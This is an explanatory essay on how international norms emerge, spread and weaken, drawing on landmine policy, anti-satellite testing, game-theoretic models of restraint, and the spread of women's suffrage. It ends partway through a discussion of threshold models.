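# How international norms emerge and why some decay: theory and evidence from arms control and nuclear restraint

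## What an international norm is and how one is recognised

An international norm is a shared standard of how states ought to behave. Governments judge one another by such standards on trade, diplomacy, refugees, prisoners and other matters, usually with no court or police force to enforce them. In war, norms concern whom soldiers may attack and which weapons they may use. Weapons are a hard test of whether ideas of right and wrong affect how states behave, because a government that gives up a useful weapon may fight at a disadvantage.

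In September 1997 diplomats in Oslo finished a treaty banning antipersonnel landmines, which a footstep sets off. In *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters* (1997), President Clinton gave the defence of South Korea as one reason the United States would not sign. The 37,000 American troops there and their South Korean allies faced an army of one million, 27 miles from Seoul, and counted on mines to slow an attack. Clinton argued that these mines did not contribute to the problem the treaty addressed, because they lay along a demilitarised zone with no villages or civilians. A White House fact sheet issued the same day, *U.S. Requirements for Landmines in Korea* (1997), added that fences and signs marked the minefields and that any unmarked American mines would destroy themselves within 15 days.

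In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) read explanations of this kind as evidence that a norm against landmines was already emerging, even though the treaty would not open for signature until December and the United States was declining to obey it. Without such a norm, they argue, the United States would have had no need to mention its mines in Korea, let alone justify them.

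### Definitions

Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn't a Norm?*, divides that definition into three parts, all of which a community must share: an actor, an action that others expect of that actor, and a sense that the actor ought to do it. "States ought not to lay antipersonnel mines" meets these conditions. "Nobody should lose a leg to a forgotten mine" is a moral principle rather than a norm because it names no actor, which leaves campaigners with no particular violator to shame. Clinton claimed credit for $153 million in American spending on mine clearance since 1993, but that spending does not fit the definition either, because a government that spent less would probably have met no outrage. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, meaning good to do but not wrong to omit.

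The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp, in *What a Theory of Social Norms and Institutions Should Look Like* (2020), treats norms as "oughtness statements" that individuals accept. Both definitions include an "ought", and in most cases they identify the same norms. But Opp's doesn't refer to identity, and it means one could in principle measure a norm's existence by how many people accept the statement and how firmly they accept it. When the definition is applied to states, it is unclear whether the cabinet's, the generals' or the public's acceptance matters.

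A newer paper, *What are social norms? (2026)*, argues that people make a norm by expressing support for it to one another, much as legislators make a law by voting, and rejects attitudes as the basis of norms. If every government privately disliked landmines but none had ever said so, there would be a norm under Opp's definition but not under the 2026 account. The difference matters less in research on states, because scholars can rarely observe what a government privately accepts and have to work from what it says and does.

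Finnemore and Sikkink also repeat a common distinction between regulative norms, which constrain behaviour, and constitutive norms, which create new actors, interests or categories. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the ban on acquiring the bomb is regulative, while the category of "nuclear-weapon state", open only to countries that had tested a device before 1967, is constitutive because it created a new legal status.

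A norm can meet these definitions without being morally good. Slaveholders and many people who owned no slaves thought slavery was appropriate, and Finnemore and Sikkink argue that it could not have existed without that belief.

### Treaties, custom, habits and taboos

A treaty is a written commitment that can exist without a corresponding norm. In 1907 a group of states signed a declaration against dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". It was to remain in force until the end of a third peace conference, which never met, so it has arguably never lapsed, but hardly anyone outside the legal profession remembers it. Public opinion can also differ from a treaty that a state has ratified. The United States has joined the UN convention against torture, yet Jurkovich cites a 2016 Reuters poll in which 63 percent of Americans said torture was "often" or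 "sometimes" justified and only 15 percent said it never was.

Customary international law binds states even if they have not signed a treaty. It requires a general practice among states and a belief that the law demands it. The ban on poisoned weapons, for example, appears in the Hague rules of 1907, and the Nuremberg tribunal held in 1946 that those rules had become part of the customs of war by 1939. A norm can emerge before customary law does. In 1997 several of the largest armies still used landmines, so there was no general practice of doing without them, but governments were already making excuses for relying on them.

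A habit differs from a norm in that it carries no sense of "ought". NATO armies have long fired 5.56 mm rifle cartridges, and when the US Army chose a 6.8 mm rifle in 2022, critics worried about weight and supply, but nobody called the choice morally wrong. Some scholars use "norm" for such patterns too. Hechter and Opp, in their *Introduction* to a 2001 collection of studies, describe a looser definition under which a regularity counts as a norm if people expect it and departing from it has disadvantages. The 5.56 mm cartridge might meet that definition. Research on international relations mostly uses the stricter sense.

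A taboo is a norm so strong that people treat breaking it as almost unthinkable. The norm against using biological weapons is a good candidate, since no government today openly claims a right to use them. The most famous candidate is the nuclear taboo, Nina Tannenwald's term for a moral inhibition against using nuclear weapons first.

### Two reasons for restraint

The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen distinguished two kinds of reasoning that could lead a state to follow a norm. Under a logic of consequences, a government weighs the advantages and disadvantages of its options and picks the one it expects to have the best result. Under a logic of appropriateness, it asks what a state of its kind does in such a situation.

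American governments have used both kinds of argument to defend their landmine policies. In 2020 the White House argued from consequences when it cancelled an Obama-era ban on using antipersonnel mines outside Korea, saying the limits could put American forces at "a severe disadvantage". In 1997 a reporter asked Clinton whether it pained him to be in the company of Russia, China, Iran and Iraq, which, like the United States, would not be signing the mine ban treaty. "We're not in their company," he replied, and he listed the mines that the United States had already destroyed. He had just spent several minutes on military arguments, but he answered this question by saying what sort of country the United States was.

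The two logics are hard to distinguish in practice. A government may avoid a shameful act because it feels shame or because shame would lose it allies and votes, and the two motives look the same from outside. Hechter and Opp suggest that someone who has internalised a norm feels guilt even when nobody finds out, whereas someone who only fears punishment can relax once the risk of detection is gone. Secret cases would therefore be the most informative, but their records usually open decades later. Finnemore and Sikkink think it is a mistake to oppose the two logics, because campaigners calculate how to change what others consider appropriate, and the mix of motives changes as a norm spreads from a few states to most.

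### What an excuse proves

Jurkovich doubts that justifications are good evidence of a norm. People also give moral reasons for optional good deeds, so a researcher who searches speeches for phrases like "the right thing to do" will find norms where there are none. Jurkovich's own test for a norm is whether others shame or punish those who violate it.

This objection seems right about praise but weaker about excuses. Donor governments that call their aid "responsible" are claiming credit, whereas Clinton was trying to avoid blame, which politicians seldom do unless they expect someone to blame them. Jurkovich's test also has a gap, because it gives no result when nobody breaks the rule. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so nobody knows how others would respond to a violation today.

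A more serious difficulty is that an excuse may be evidence of a different norm from the one under study. Stimmer (2025), in *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation*, distinguishes between the justification a state draws from a norm and its conclusion about how to act, and states can agree on one while disagreeing on the other. Clinton accepted both the justification, that mines maimed civilians, and the conclusion, that all countries should stop using them, but he asked for time and for an exception for certain antitank systems. The White House's *Changes to U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Policy* (2022) took a similar position, giving up the mines everywhere except Korea because of the "unique circumstances" there.

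In December 2025 the Department of War (2025) removed all geographic limits on landmine use. In its memorandum, the department calls the weapon a "force multiplier" and does not apologise for it. It also promises to limit harm to non-combatants, requires mines to destroy themselves within 30 days, and cites the rules on mines that the United States has accepted under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. These commitments are decent evidence for noncombatant immunity, the rule that armies must not attack civilians deliberately or harm them out of proportion to the military gain, but poor evidence that Washington still accepts a norm against landmines as such. Amnesty International provided better evidence of that norm when it condemned the change for "eroding the prohibition". Its protest shows that somebody still holds the standard,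 but not how many governments do.

### Strength and compliance

Norm strength is how widely and firmly a norm is accepted. Finnemore and Sikkink insist on identifying a norm separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain, because inferring the norm's strength from that behaviour makes the explanation circular. Suppose thirty states stop laying mines, and a researcher concludes from this alone that the norm against mines has become strong. The researcher cannot then use the norm's strength to explain why the states stopped. The conclusion would have been the same if they had stopped because they had made peace with their neighbours or run out of mines.

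Separating a norm's existence from compliance with it makes the norm's influence harder to show. *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of a book by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, sets out the sceptic's question of why, if the same norm is in place when people obey it and when they do not, anyone should believe that it influenced either. The best reply is to measure acceptance first, from evidence other than obedience, and then check whether states that accept the norm more firmly show more restraint than others facing the same military temptation. If they do not, the sceptic has a point. Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, call it a misconception that compliance is the best gauge of whether a norm is under challenge. Their argument is part of a wider dispute over whether norms disappear at all.

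Scholars agree less on how to measure acceptance. Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon (2021), in *Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations*, complain that scholars constantly call norms strong or weak without an agreed measure. They define strength as the extent of collective expectations. Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, sort the usual measures into three groups: legal character and institutions; compliance and implementation; and concordance, roughly agreement in what states say. They report that these approaches have often led to competing conclusions.

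In a hypothetical world of 200 states, a norm holds that states ought not to fly armed drones over towns at night. Thirty states own such drones, ten of those thirty are at war, and five of those ten break the rule.

| Measure | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | 40 of 200 states have joined a treaty, which has no inspectors | Weak |
| Compliance, all states | 195 of 200 obey (97.5%) | Very strong |
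| Compliance, drone owners at war | 5 of 10 obey (50%) | Weak |
| Implementation | 12 of 30 owners have put the rule in their military manuals (40%) | Middling |
| Agreement in what states say | 180 of 200 voted for a UN resolution, and all five violators deny the flights | Strong |

The two compliance figures describe the same year and the same five violators. The lower figure is more informative because most of the 195 complying states own no armed drones and could not break the rule. Even that figure can mislead. If the wars end next year, compliance will rise to 100 percent although no government has changed its mind. If the five states instead keep breaking the rule but stop denying it and publicly reject the rule, compliance will stay the same even though the norm has clearly weakened.

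Law and votes are imperfect evidence of a norm too. Simmons and Jo (2019), in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, point out that treaties do not always signal deeper acceptance, that resolutions are often compromises, and that strong norms sometimes coexist with weak law. They see the literature settling on a combination of written rules, state behaviour and responses to violations, and they also ask who supports the norm. Support from countries with different cultures and interests, and from groups outside government, should last better than support from similar countries, because a single shock is less likely to weaken all of it at once. In the invented case, it would matter a good deal whether the 180 votes included most of the thirty drone owners or only ten.

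## Why states come to want a norm

In November 2021 Russia fired a missile at one of its own dead satellites. The explosion left more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, sheltered in their capsules. The following April the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of this kind. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make the same promise.

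The obvious explanation is that states wanted this norm because debris threatens their satellites. Karl-Dieter Opp's general theory of norms relies on the same kind of explanation. His instrumentality proposition holds that norms emerge when they help a group of actors reach their goals. Opp developed it for people in everyday life, such as smokers and protesters, so whether it also applies to governments is an open question.

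### From a shared goal to a norm

Opp's argument starts from a goal that several actors share, in this case orbits that stay safe to use. A norm would have to help them reach that goal, and individual actors must have their own reasons to do what brings the norm about, such as stating the rule in public, keeping it before others do, or criticising those who break it.

The United States operated more satellites than any other country and had already shot one down in 2008, so it had a lot to protect and little to give up by promising not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. A country with few satellites that still hoped to test such a missile would have given up more by making the same promise.

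Opp rejects the functionalist version of the idea, in which a norm appears simply because the group needs it. That version leaves out individual incentives. Bendor and Swistak (2001), in *The Evolution of Norms*, point out that a complete functionalist argument has to name some pressure that selects useful rules, as bankruptcy eliminates firms that make no profit. Otherwise it explains the norm by an effect that comes after it. A norm against debris-producing tests would have been just as useful in 2007, when a Chinese test produced even more debris than the Russian one, yet India carried out its own test in 2019. Something besides usefulness must explain why the promises came in 2022.

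Functionalism also has trouble explaining harmful norms. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod recalls that in 1804 Alexander Hamilton wrote down five reasons to refuse a duel with Aaron Burr, including his family, his creditors and how little he stood to gain. Hamilton accepted anyway because he thought refusing would end his usefulness in public life, and Burr killed him. Hechter and Opp cite critics who call the instrumental theory "too rosy" because it gives no reason to expect duels and vendettas. This criticism applies more to functionalism than to Opp's account, since Hamilton had a personal incentive to comply even though duelling did his society no good. But that incentive existed only because duelling was already a norm, so it helps explain how the norm lasted but does not explain how it began.

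### Norms that nobody planned

Opp distinguishes norms that people create deliberately from norms that arise as a by-product, such as the norm against smoking in company. A diner who asks the man at the next table to put out his cigarette only wants clean air for the evening. If enough diners do the same, smokers learn to expect objections and a general rule forms.

Diplomatic immunity may have grown in a similar way, as rulers spared foreign envoys because they wanted their own to return alive. The promises not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests are closer to a deliberate attempt to create a norm, because the United States said openly that it wanted other states to follow.

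However, people who are harmed do not always object. *Smoking and Social Interaction*, an economic model from Helsinki, describes non-smokers who put up with smoke when accommodating smokers is the custom, even though it bothers them more than they enjoy the company. An existing norm can thus keep people from making the small complaints that would lead to a new one.

### Externalities and the problem of punishment

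The sociologist James Coleman gave the best-known account of why people want norms, based on externalities, the good or bad effects of one actor's behaviour on others who did not choose it. In Opp's reconstruction, *Externalities, Social Networks and the Emergence of Norms* (2018), people want a norm when an action has similar externalities for a number of them and they cannot simply buy the right to control it.

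A non-smoker could buy that right by paying a smoker to stop, but Opp notes that people might then take up smoking to collect the money. Governments have faced the same problem. In 1994 the United States agreed to arrange fuel oil and two reactors for North Korea in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme, and critics complained that the deal rewarded North Korea for starting the programme.

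Opp adds that people want a rule only once the harm passes some threshold. They put up with crying children on trains, for example, and Germany's federal court has held that neighbours must tolerate some trumpet practice.

In Coleman's account, a norm emerges only if those who want it can apply sanctions, meaning rewards or punishments intended to change what others do. They then face the second-order free-rider problem, in which everyone gains if violators are punished but each would rather leave the punishing to others. Coleman illustrated this with Aesop's fable of the mice who agree that somebody should hang a bell on the cat. The bell would make all the mice safer, but none volunteers. They could pressure one mouse to do it, but each would rather leave that task to the others too.

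Axelrod simulated this problem on a computer. Twenty players had repeated chances to cheat. A cheat gained 3 points and took 1 from every other player. Any player who saw the cheating could punish it, which took 9 points from the cheat and 2 from the punisher. Players with poor scores dropped out and the strategies of successful ones spread. Cheating fell quickly at first, because many players were willing to punish it. Then the willingness to punish fell too, because punishing lowered the punisher's score and brought no benefit, and cheating became a good strategy again. After 100 rounds of selection, two of the five runs had a great deal of cheating and almost no punishment, and only one had anything like a norm.

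Axelrod then let players punish those who saw cheating and did nothing, a rule he calls a metanorm. Cheating became rare in all five new runs. The result requires players to be fairly willing to punish at the start, and it assumes they are as angry at bystanders as at cheats. Axelrod calls the mechanism speculative. In his international example, from 1982, the United States asked its allies to stop supplying parts for a Soviet gas pipeline, to punish Moscow for its part in suppressing Poland's Solidarity movement. The allies refused to bear the cost, and the United States put sanctions on foreign companies that defied the ban. It lifted them that November and the pipeline went ahead, so punishing bystanders can also be more of a burden than a government will accept.

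Coleman's solution was social ties, which let people share the work of punishing and thank those who do it. Opp doubts that closer ties always help, because people hesitate to punish a good friend. He suspects that punishment rises with closeness up to a point and then falls. When a cause is dangerous or hopeless, friends may praise one another for staying out of it. If the same is true of governments, a state's closest allies will be poor at enforcing norms against it.

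Opp also objects that Coleman explains why people sanction one another but leaves out the norm itself. A norm might lead to sanctions, sanctions might lead people to accept a norm, or close ties might produce both. Overbo (2025) reports in *A Model of Social Norm Dynamics* that the philosopher Jon Elster was harsher, calling Coleman's theory "a piece of crypto-functionalism". Elster meant that the theory, though framed in terms of individuals, still treats a norm's benefits as if they were its causes. That seems too harsh about the demand side, where Coleman says explicitly that people may want a norm and not get one. Elster has a stronger case on the supply side. Overbo observes that real societies often overcome free riding, which makes it tempting to assume the problem is solved when a theory of norms has to explain how that happens.

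### Who benefits and who has to obey

Coleman called a norm conjoint when the people who benefit from it are also the people it restricts, and disjoint when they are separate groups. Overbo gives voting as an example of a conjoint norm, since the citizens who feel pressure to vote also live with the result. The rule that dog owners must clean up after their pets is closer to disjoint, because the owners do the work and everyone else benefits. But pure cases are rare, and even here the owners benefit too, because they use the same pavement.

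A ban on anti-satellite tests is mostly conjoint for the United States, which could run such tests and would suffer from the debris of other countries' tests. A ban on landmines is much more disjoint, because it restricts armies but mostly benefits farmers and children in countries such as Cambodia and Angola. The American soldiers in Korea whom Clinton wanted to protect were not the people the ban would save, which helps explain why his government could recognise the norm's value and still not want to obey it. When the people a norm restricts are not the people it benefits, Coleman expected the beneficiaries to try to persuade the others that the rule is right, because people who have internalised a norm need less policing.

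A powerful group can also impose a norm on a weaker one. Axelrod argues that a norm starts more easily if it serves a powerful few, whose punishments alone may be enough to establish it. The United States and the Soviet Union both worked to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and they could do so without coordinating in detail. But Axelrod's article also contains a counterexample. Colonialism lasted for centuries, then became intolerable within about two decades of the Second World War, at the expense of some of the most powerful states.

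### Ranchers, bikers and a combined theory

The legal scholar Robert Ellickson studied how ranchers and farmers in Shasta County, California, dealt with stray cattle. *The Irrelevance of Law*, a review of his book in Reason, reports that good neighbours almost never went to court, even under severe provocation. According to the economist Bryan Caplan, Ellickson found that people relied on common-sense norms because learning the law and going through formal procedures was too burdensome. Ellickson argues more generally that close-knit groups tend to develop norms that maximise their members' welfare.

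Opp (2026), in *How to integrate theories of norm emergence*, combines this account with Coleman's. Coleman linked close relationships directly to norms, but Opp places cooperation and transaction costs (the trouble and expense of reaching and enforcing agreements) between them. He adds "overarching norms" as a condition, which in Shasta County would include the general expectation that neighbours cooperate. He also accepts that some norms have nothing to do with harm to others. The rules of the Hells Angels motorcycle club, for example, signal that members are different from outsiders and committed to the group.

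Each addition has a plausible counterpart among states, though these examples apply Opp's ideas rather than test them. A standing forum like the CCW makes it easier for states to meet, although its consensus rule makes it harder for them to agree. Campaigners against landmines could appeal to the overarching norm of noncombatant immunity. Signalling could explain why a country that owns no mines would renounce them, and it fits Clinton's insistence that the United States was not in the company of Iran and Iraq.

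### An illustration with two states

Suppose two states decide every year whether to show restraint or arm. If both show restraint, each gets a payoff of R = 3. If both arm, each gets P = 1. A state that arms alone gets T = 5 and leaves the other with 0. The numbers are invented for illustration, and Bendor and Swistak use the same ones for people who exchange favours.

If the states meet only once, each does better by arming, whether the other holds back (5 rather than 3) or arms (1 rather than 0). Both therefore arm and get 1, even though they share an interest in mutual restraint, which would give each of them 3.

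Repetition can change this. Let d, the discount factor, be the value a government puts on a payoff next year relative to the same payoff now. If d = 0.9, ten points next year are worth nine today. Let p be the chance each year that the other side detects cheating, after which both sides arm permanently.

A state that cheats gains T − R this year. If the other side detects it, the state loses R − P in every later year, and the present value of that loss is d(R − P)/(1 − d). Restraint holds if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

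p · d(R − P)/(1 − d) ≥ T − R

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives

d · p · (R − P) ≥ (1 − d) · (T − R)

The same condition applies to a state that plans to keep cheating until someone catches it, because it faces the same choice every year. With these payoffs, T − R and R − P both equal 2, so the condition simplifies to p ≥ (1 − d)/d.

| Discount factor d | Lowest yearly chance of detection at which restraint holds |
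|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |

A patient government will keep its word even if the other side has only a one-in-nine chance each year of catching it cheating. At d = 0.6, which might describe a government that fears losing power or a war soon, the chance has to be two in three. Below 0.5, even certain detection is not enough. Better monitoring can therefore make up for some impatience, but only if there is something to monitor. An inspector can count missile silos more easily than check what a drone's software allows. The model also assumes that a state cannot tell from its own payoff that the other has cheated, which is reasonable if the advantage of secret weapons would show only in a war.

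The illustration has only two states, so it leaves out the second-order free-rider problem. The victim does the punishing and gains from it, because arming in reply brings 1 instead of 0. Among many states, outsiders would have to join in the punishment. The illustration also doesn't test whether a way of behaving can survive in a population where more successful strategies spread. Bendor and Swistak apply this stricter test of stability and prove that rules under which only the injured party retaliates fail it in every game of any strategic interest, so stable rules need punishment by third parties.

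The calculation also does not require either state to think that arming is wrong. The two states have a norm under Axelrod's definition, which requires only that actors usually behave in a certain way and often punish those who do not. Under Opp's own definition, they have a stable arrangement that needs something more to become a norm. Opp suggests that people who accept a duty to help reduce a harm will find it consistent to believe that the harm itself ought to stop. That may well be true, but it is a guess about psychology that does not follow from the incentives alone.

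### From people to governments

In some ways the theory should fit states better than it fits people. There are fewer than 200 states, they know one another, and they expect to deal with one another for decades. Overbo doubts that private agreements could explain norms in large populations, because even 100 people might need hundreds of separate contracts. States can avoid this problem by putting the whole bargain into one treaty.

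In other ways, states are less like Ellickson's close-knit group. Power in such a group is widely spread and information about who did what travels easily, whereas a few states have most of the power and military programmes are secret.

Different parts of a state can also have different goals. The army that wants a weapon and the foreign ministry that has to defend it abroad may disagree, and an election can change which of them prevails. Coleman argues in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990) that an explanation can stop at the level of firms or other organisations if it gives enough understanding to intervene successfully. For other purposes, it has to go down to the people who control them. By that standard, treating states as single actors is probably enough to explain why countries with many satellites dislike space debris, but not why American policy on landmines changed in 2020, 2022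 and 2025 while the military situation in Korea stayed much the same.

Some evidence suggests that state interests shape norms. In the collection that Hechter and Opp introduce, Hechter and Elizabeth Borland traced the norm that peoples may choose their own government. Governments have mostly applied it to overseas colonies and seldom to minorities inside existing states, as one would expect if powerful states interpret it to suit themselves. But this evidence concerns how states apply a norm, which is easier to observe than how the norm originated. Direct tests of whether interests give rise to norms are scarce even for individuals. In 2018 Opp counted only one rigorous empirical study of Coleman's theory, which examined Wikipedia.

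### Rival norms and disinterested campaigners

Several norms may serve the same goal. In 1996 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on rules that let armies keep antipersonnel mines if the mines self-destructed or lay in fenced and marked fields. A year later negotiators in Oslo chose a total ban. Either rule would have saved many civilians if armies had obeyed it, so protecting civilians cannot explain why most states later joined the ban. Axelrod's point about powerful states would lead us to expect the milder rule to prevail, because the United States, Russia and China all preferred it.

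Game theory narrows the choice of norm only a little. In the illustration above, permanent arming is as self-sustaining as restraint, because a state that expects the other to arm does best by arming too. Bendor and Swistak prove that norms that leave everyone worse off can be stable, but that efficient norms are more stable than inefficient ones. The second result gives some reason for optimism over the long run, but it doesn't help to choose between two rules that are both better than none. The focal point is a more promising idea. Overbo explains it with two travellers who have lost touch in Paris and both go to the Eiffel Tower because it stands out. In the same way, "no mines" stands out more than a rule about fences and self-destruct timers. Opp's theory could accommodate focal points, but it doesn't predict them.

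Coleman derives the demand for a norm from those who feel the externality. The hardest cases for his account are norm entrepreneurs (people and organisations that campaign for a new norm) who gain nothing from it themselves. Jody Williams, who coordinated the international campaign against landmines and shared the 1997 Nobel peace prize with it, lived in Vermont and was in no danger from mines at home.

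Opp's account allows for more motives, because a goal need not be selfish. His list of incentives for joining a common effort includes how much people care about the result, how much influence they think they have (often more than they really do), a sense of duty to take part, and standing within their group. Axelrod adds that some people enjoy enforcing rules, so they benefit from punishing others.

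A theory that admits every motive can never be proved wrong. If a researcher sees a campaign and concludes that the campaigners must have wanted something from it, the theory has explained nothing. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring motives separately from behaviour. Opp did this for norms of political protest by surveying the same East Germans in 1993 and 1996, and Hechter and Opp report that the data confirmed many of his propositions. But those respondents were deciding whether to protest about their own country's politics, and had a stake in the outcome that a campaigner in Vermont does not have in the minefields of Cambodia.

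## How a norm spreads from a few states to most

Henry Dunant, a banker from Geneva, was a forerunner of Jody Williams. After seeing the wounded at the battle of Solferino in northern Italy in 1859, he helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. In 1864 a group of European states signed the first Geneva Convention, which protected wounded soldiers and the people who treated them. Finnemore and Sikkink doubt that anyone can explain the motives of such norm entrepreneurs without referring to empathy, altruism or belief in the idea itself.

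Finnemore and Sikkink divide a norm's life cycle into three stages. A norm emerges while norm entrepreneurs persuade a few governments to adopt it. If enough governments do, it passes a tipping point, after which most remaining states follow quickly in a norm cascade. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Finnemore and Sikkink drew this pattern from existing case studies rather than deducing it from a theory. They argue that each stage has its own actors, motives and mechanism.

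| Stage | Main actors | Motives | How the norm spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs and their organisations | Empathy, altruism, belief in the idea | Persuasion |
| Cascade | States that have already adopted, international organisations, campaign networks | Legitimacy, conformity, esteem | Praise, criticism, imitation |
| Internalisation | Lawyers, other professions, civil servants | Conformity | Training and habit |

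### Persuading the first governments

Norm entrepreneurs start by framing an issue, describing it in words that make people see a wrong. They always face competing ideas of what is proper. Dunant had to persuade commanders who regarded captured doctors as spoils of war. Opponents of "female circumcision" won little support under that name, because many societies value male circumcision. They won far more when they called the practice mutilation and campaigned against it as "violence against women". Some entrepreneurs deliberately break the rules of good behaviour, as the suffragettes did by smashing windows and going on hunger strike.

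Campaigners may also have to change what people think is good for them. Most women did not at first share the suffragists' view that they needed the vote. This complicates Opp's instrumentality proposition, which starts from goals actors already have, because the campaign itself created some of the demand for the vote.

Entrepreneurs also need an organisational platform. Some build their own, like the Red Cross, and others work inside an organisation that also does other work, which can affect what they can promote. At the World Bank, many economists resisted norms about meeting the basic needs of the poor because they could not quantify the costs and benefits. A lender like the Bank has leverage over poor countries, whereas campaigners usually have only persuasion to use on a great power. Some norms have no campaigners because they grow out of what armed forces routinely do.

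### Which states have to join

Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that tipping rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted a norm. They add that some states are critical, meaning that their absence would compromise the norm's purpose. A landmine ban joined only by countries without mines would have achieved little, so it helped that Britain and France, which both produced them, declared their support in 1997. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. A norm can still spread without every critical state, as the mine ban did without the United States.

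More than a third of the world's countries have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which has been in force since 2021. But the critical states, the nine that have nuclear weapons, have not joined, so the treaty has not eliminated any warheads.

The idea of critical states is most useful when a researcher can name them in advance, for example by listing the states that make the weapon. Moral standing is harder to judge beforehand, and it is tempting to attribute it afterwards to whichever state others followed.

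### Why the rest follow

Finnemore and Sikkink argue that governments seldom adopt a norm before the tipping point unless a movement at home demands it, but that many adopt it afterwards without such pressure. The main mechanism is socialisation, in which states, international organisations and campaigners praise governments that adopt the norm and criticise those that do not, sometimes adding aid or sanctions.

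Finnemore and Sikkink suggest three reasons why states adopt a norm that other states have accepted. Citizens judge their government partly by what other countries think of it, so foreign criticism can weaken its legitimacy at home. Governments also want to show that they belong to the community of states, and leaders want others to think well of them. The evidence for the last two reasons comes mostly from experiments on individuals, and Finnemore and Sikkink concede that generalising from people to states is hard.

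If these motives matter, governments that are unsure of their standing should adopt norms most readily. Finnemore and Sikkink cite Amy Gurowitz's argument that Japan was more open than Germany to international refugee norms because it felt less secure as a political leader. The example fits this prediction, but Japan and Germany differ in many other ways that could also explain the result.

People internalise norms largely through their work. Doctors, soldiers and lawyers learn norms in training and carry them into ministries and armies, where repetition turns them into habit. The strongest norms are therefore hard to detect from the excuses people give, because people don't justify behaviour that goes unquestioned.

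### Women's suffrage

Their fullest case is women's suffrage. They date its emergence from the Seneca Falls convention in New York State in 1848. In 1893 New Zealand became the first country to give women the vote for a national parliament. The American campaigner Carrie Chapman Catt founded the International Woman Suffrage Alliance in 1904, according to Duke University Libraries' *Beyond Supply & Demand*. By 1930 twenty states had adopted women's suffrage, about a third of those that then existed. Some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, so the pace rose from roughly one country every two years after 1893 to more than two a year.

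Britain and the United States, both great powers, adopted the norm ten to twenty years after New Zealand, Australia and Finland. This is evidence against the idea that norms spread because the strongest states hold them.

*The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan, 1997) analysed the adoption of women's suffrage in 133 countries from 1890 to 1990. It found that national politics became less influential over the century and international influences grew. According to Finnemore and Sikkink, no country enfranchised women before 1930 without strong pressure from domestic suffrage organisations, but after 1930 countries did so even without that pressure.

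Other research makes the turn in 1930 look less sharp. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, counts more than thirty countries with equal voting rights by 1930, and an Oxford University Press blog post (2019) puts the total at twenty before 1920. The counts may differ because they define countries and suffrage differently. Several early adopters were soon absorbed into the Soviet Union, Norway's 1907 reform covered only women with property, and Britain's 1918 reform covered only older and wealthier women. But if thirty of about sixty states had adopted equal suffrage by 1930, either the norm tipped at half of states rather than a third, or it tipped before 1930.

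Teele also reports that in 28 percent of the countries that enfranchised women, a conqueror or colonial power imposed the change, so a desire for esteem does not explain those cases. The outside powers may plausibly have insisted on women's suffrage because they had come to see it as part of any proper constitution, but that would reflect their own norms and explain little about why these countries adopted suffrage.

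Domestic politics still mattered. The most common route to women's suffrage, in about 44 percent of countries, was gradual, with some men voting first. Teele argues that politicians in these countries supported reform when they faced close competition and expected women to vote for them. Conservatives in Chile, for instance, counted on the votes of Catholic women. Castillo, in *Motivation Alignment, Historical Cleavages, and Women's Suffrage in Latin America*, finds that before the Second World War, reform in the region happened only when electoral calculations and beliefs about the place of women both favored it.

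Teele accepts that the international consensus on women's suffrage had considerable influence after 1945. Since 1950, every new constitution that gave men the vote has given it to women on the same terms. International pressure probably made reform more likely, but domestic parties still decided when it happened. Switzerland, which had given men a lasting right to vote in 1848, did not extend it to women until 1971.

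It is also unclear why women's suffrage reached a tipping point when temperance did not, although many of the same people campaigned for both. Finnemore and Sikkink cite work by Sikkink and Margaret Keck, who argue that norms spread best when they concern legal equality or protect innocent people from bodily harm with an obvious cause. But temperance campaigners also talked about bodily harm to wives beaten by drunken husbands, so this explanation seems easier to apply once the result is known.

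The spread of women's suffrage is an imperfect guide to arms control, because governments considering a weapons ban have more reason to wait for one another. An army that gives up a weapon may suffer if its enemy keeps it, whereas women in New Zealand gained from voting regardless of what France did.

### Why tipping is hard to predict

Finnemore and Sikkink admit that scholars have no theory of why norms tip and cannot predict when or where they will. Their estimate of one-third rests on two successful campaigns, for women's suffrage and against landmines. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that the cascades against landmines and cluster munitions started earlier than Finnemore and Sikkink's account allows, because some governments wanted to be leaders and campaigners praised them for it. In Petrova's view, opposition from the great powers also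 helped these norms spread.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), shows why a fixed tipping point is unlikely. It defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. The paper's main example is a riot of 100 people, but its model applies to any yes-or-no choice that depends on how many others have made it.

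Suppose ten states are deciding whether to adopt a norm, and each has a threshold, the number of other states that must adopt before it will. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The state with threshold 0 adopts on its own. That is enough for the state with threshold 1, the two together are enough for the state with threshold 2, and eventually all ten adopt. If the second state's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first state would still adopt, but every other state would be waiting for at least two adopters, so adoption would stop at one state.

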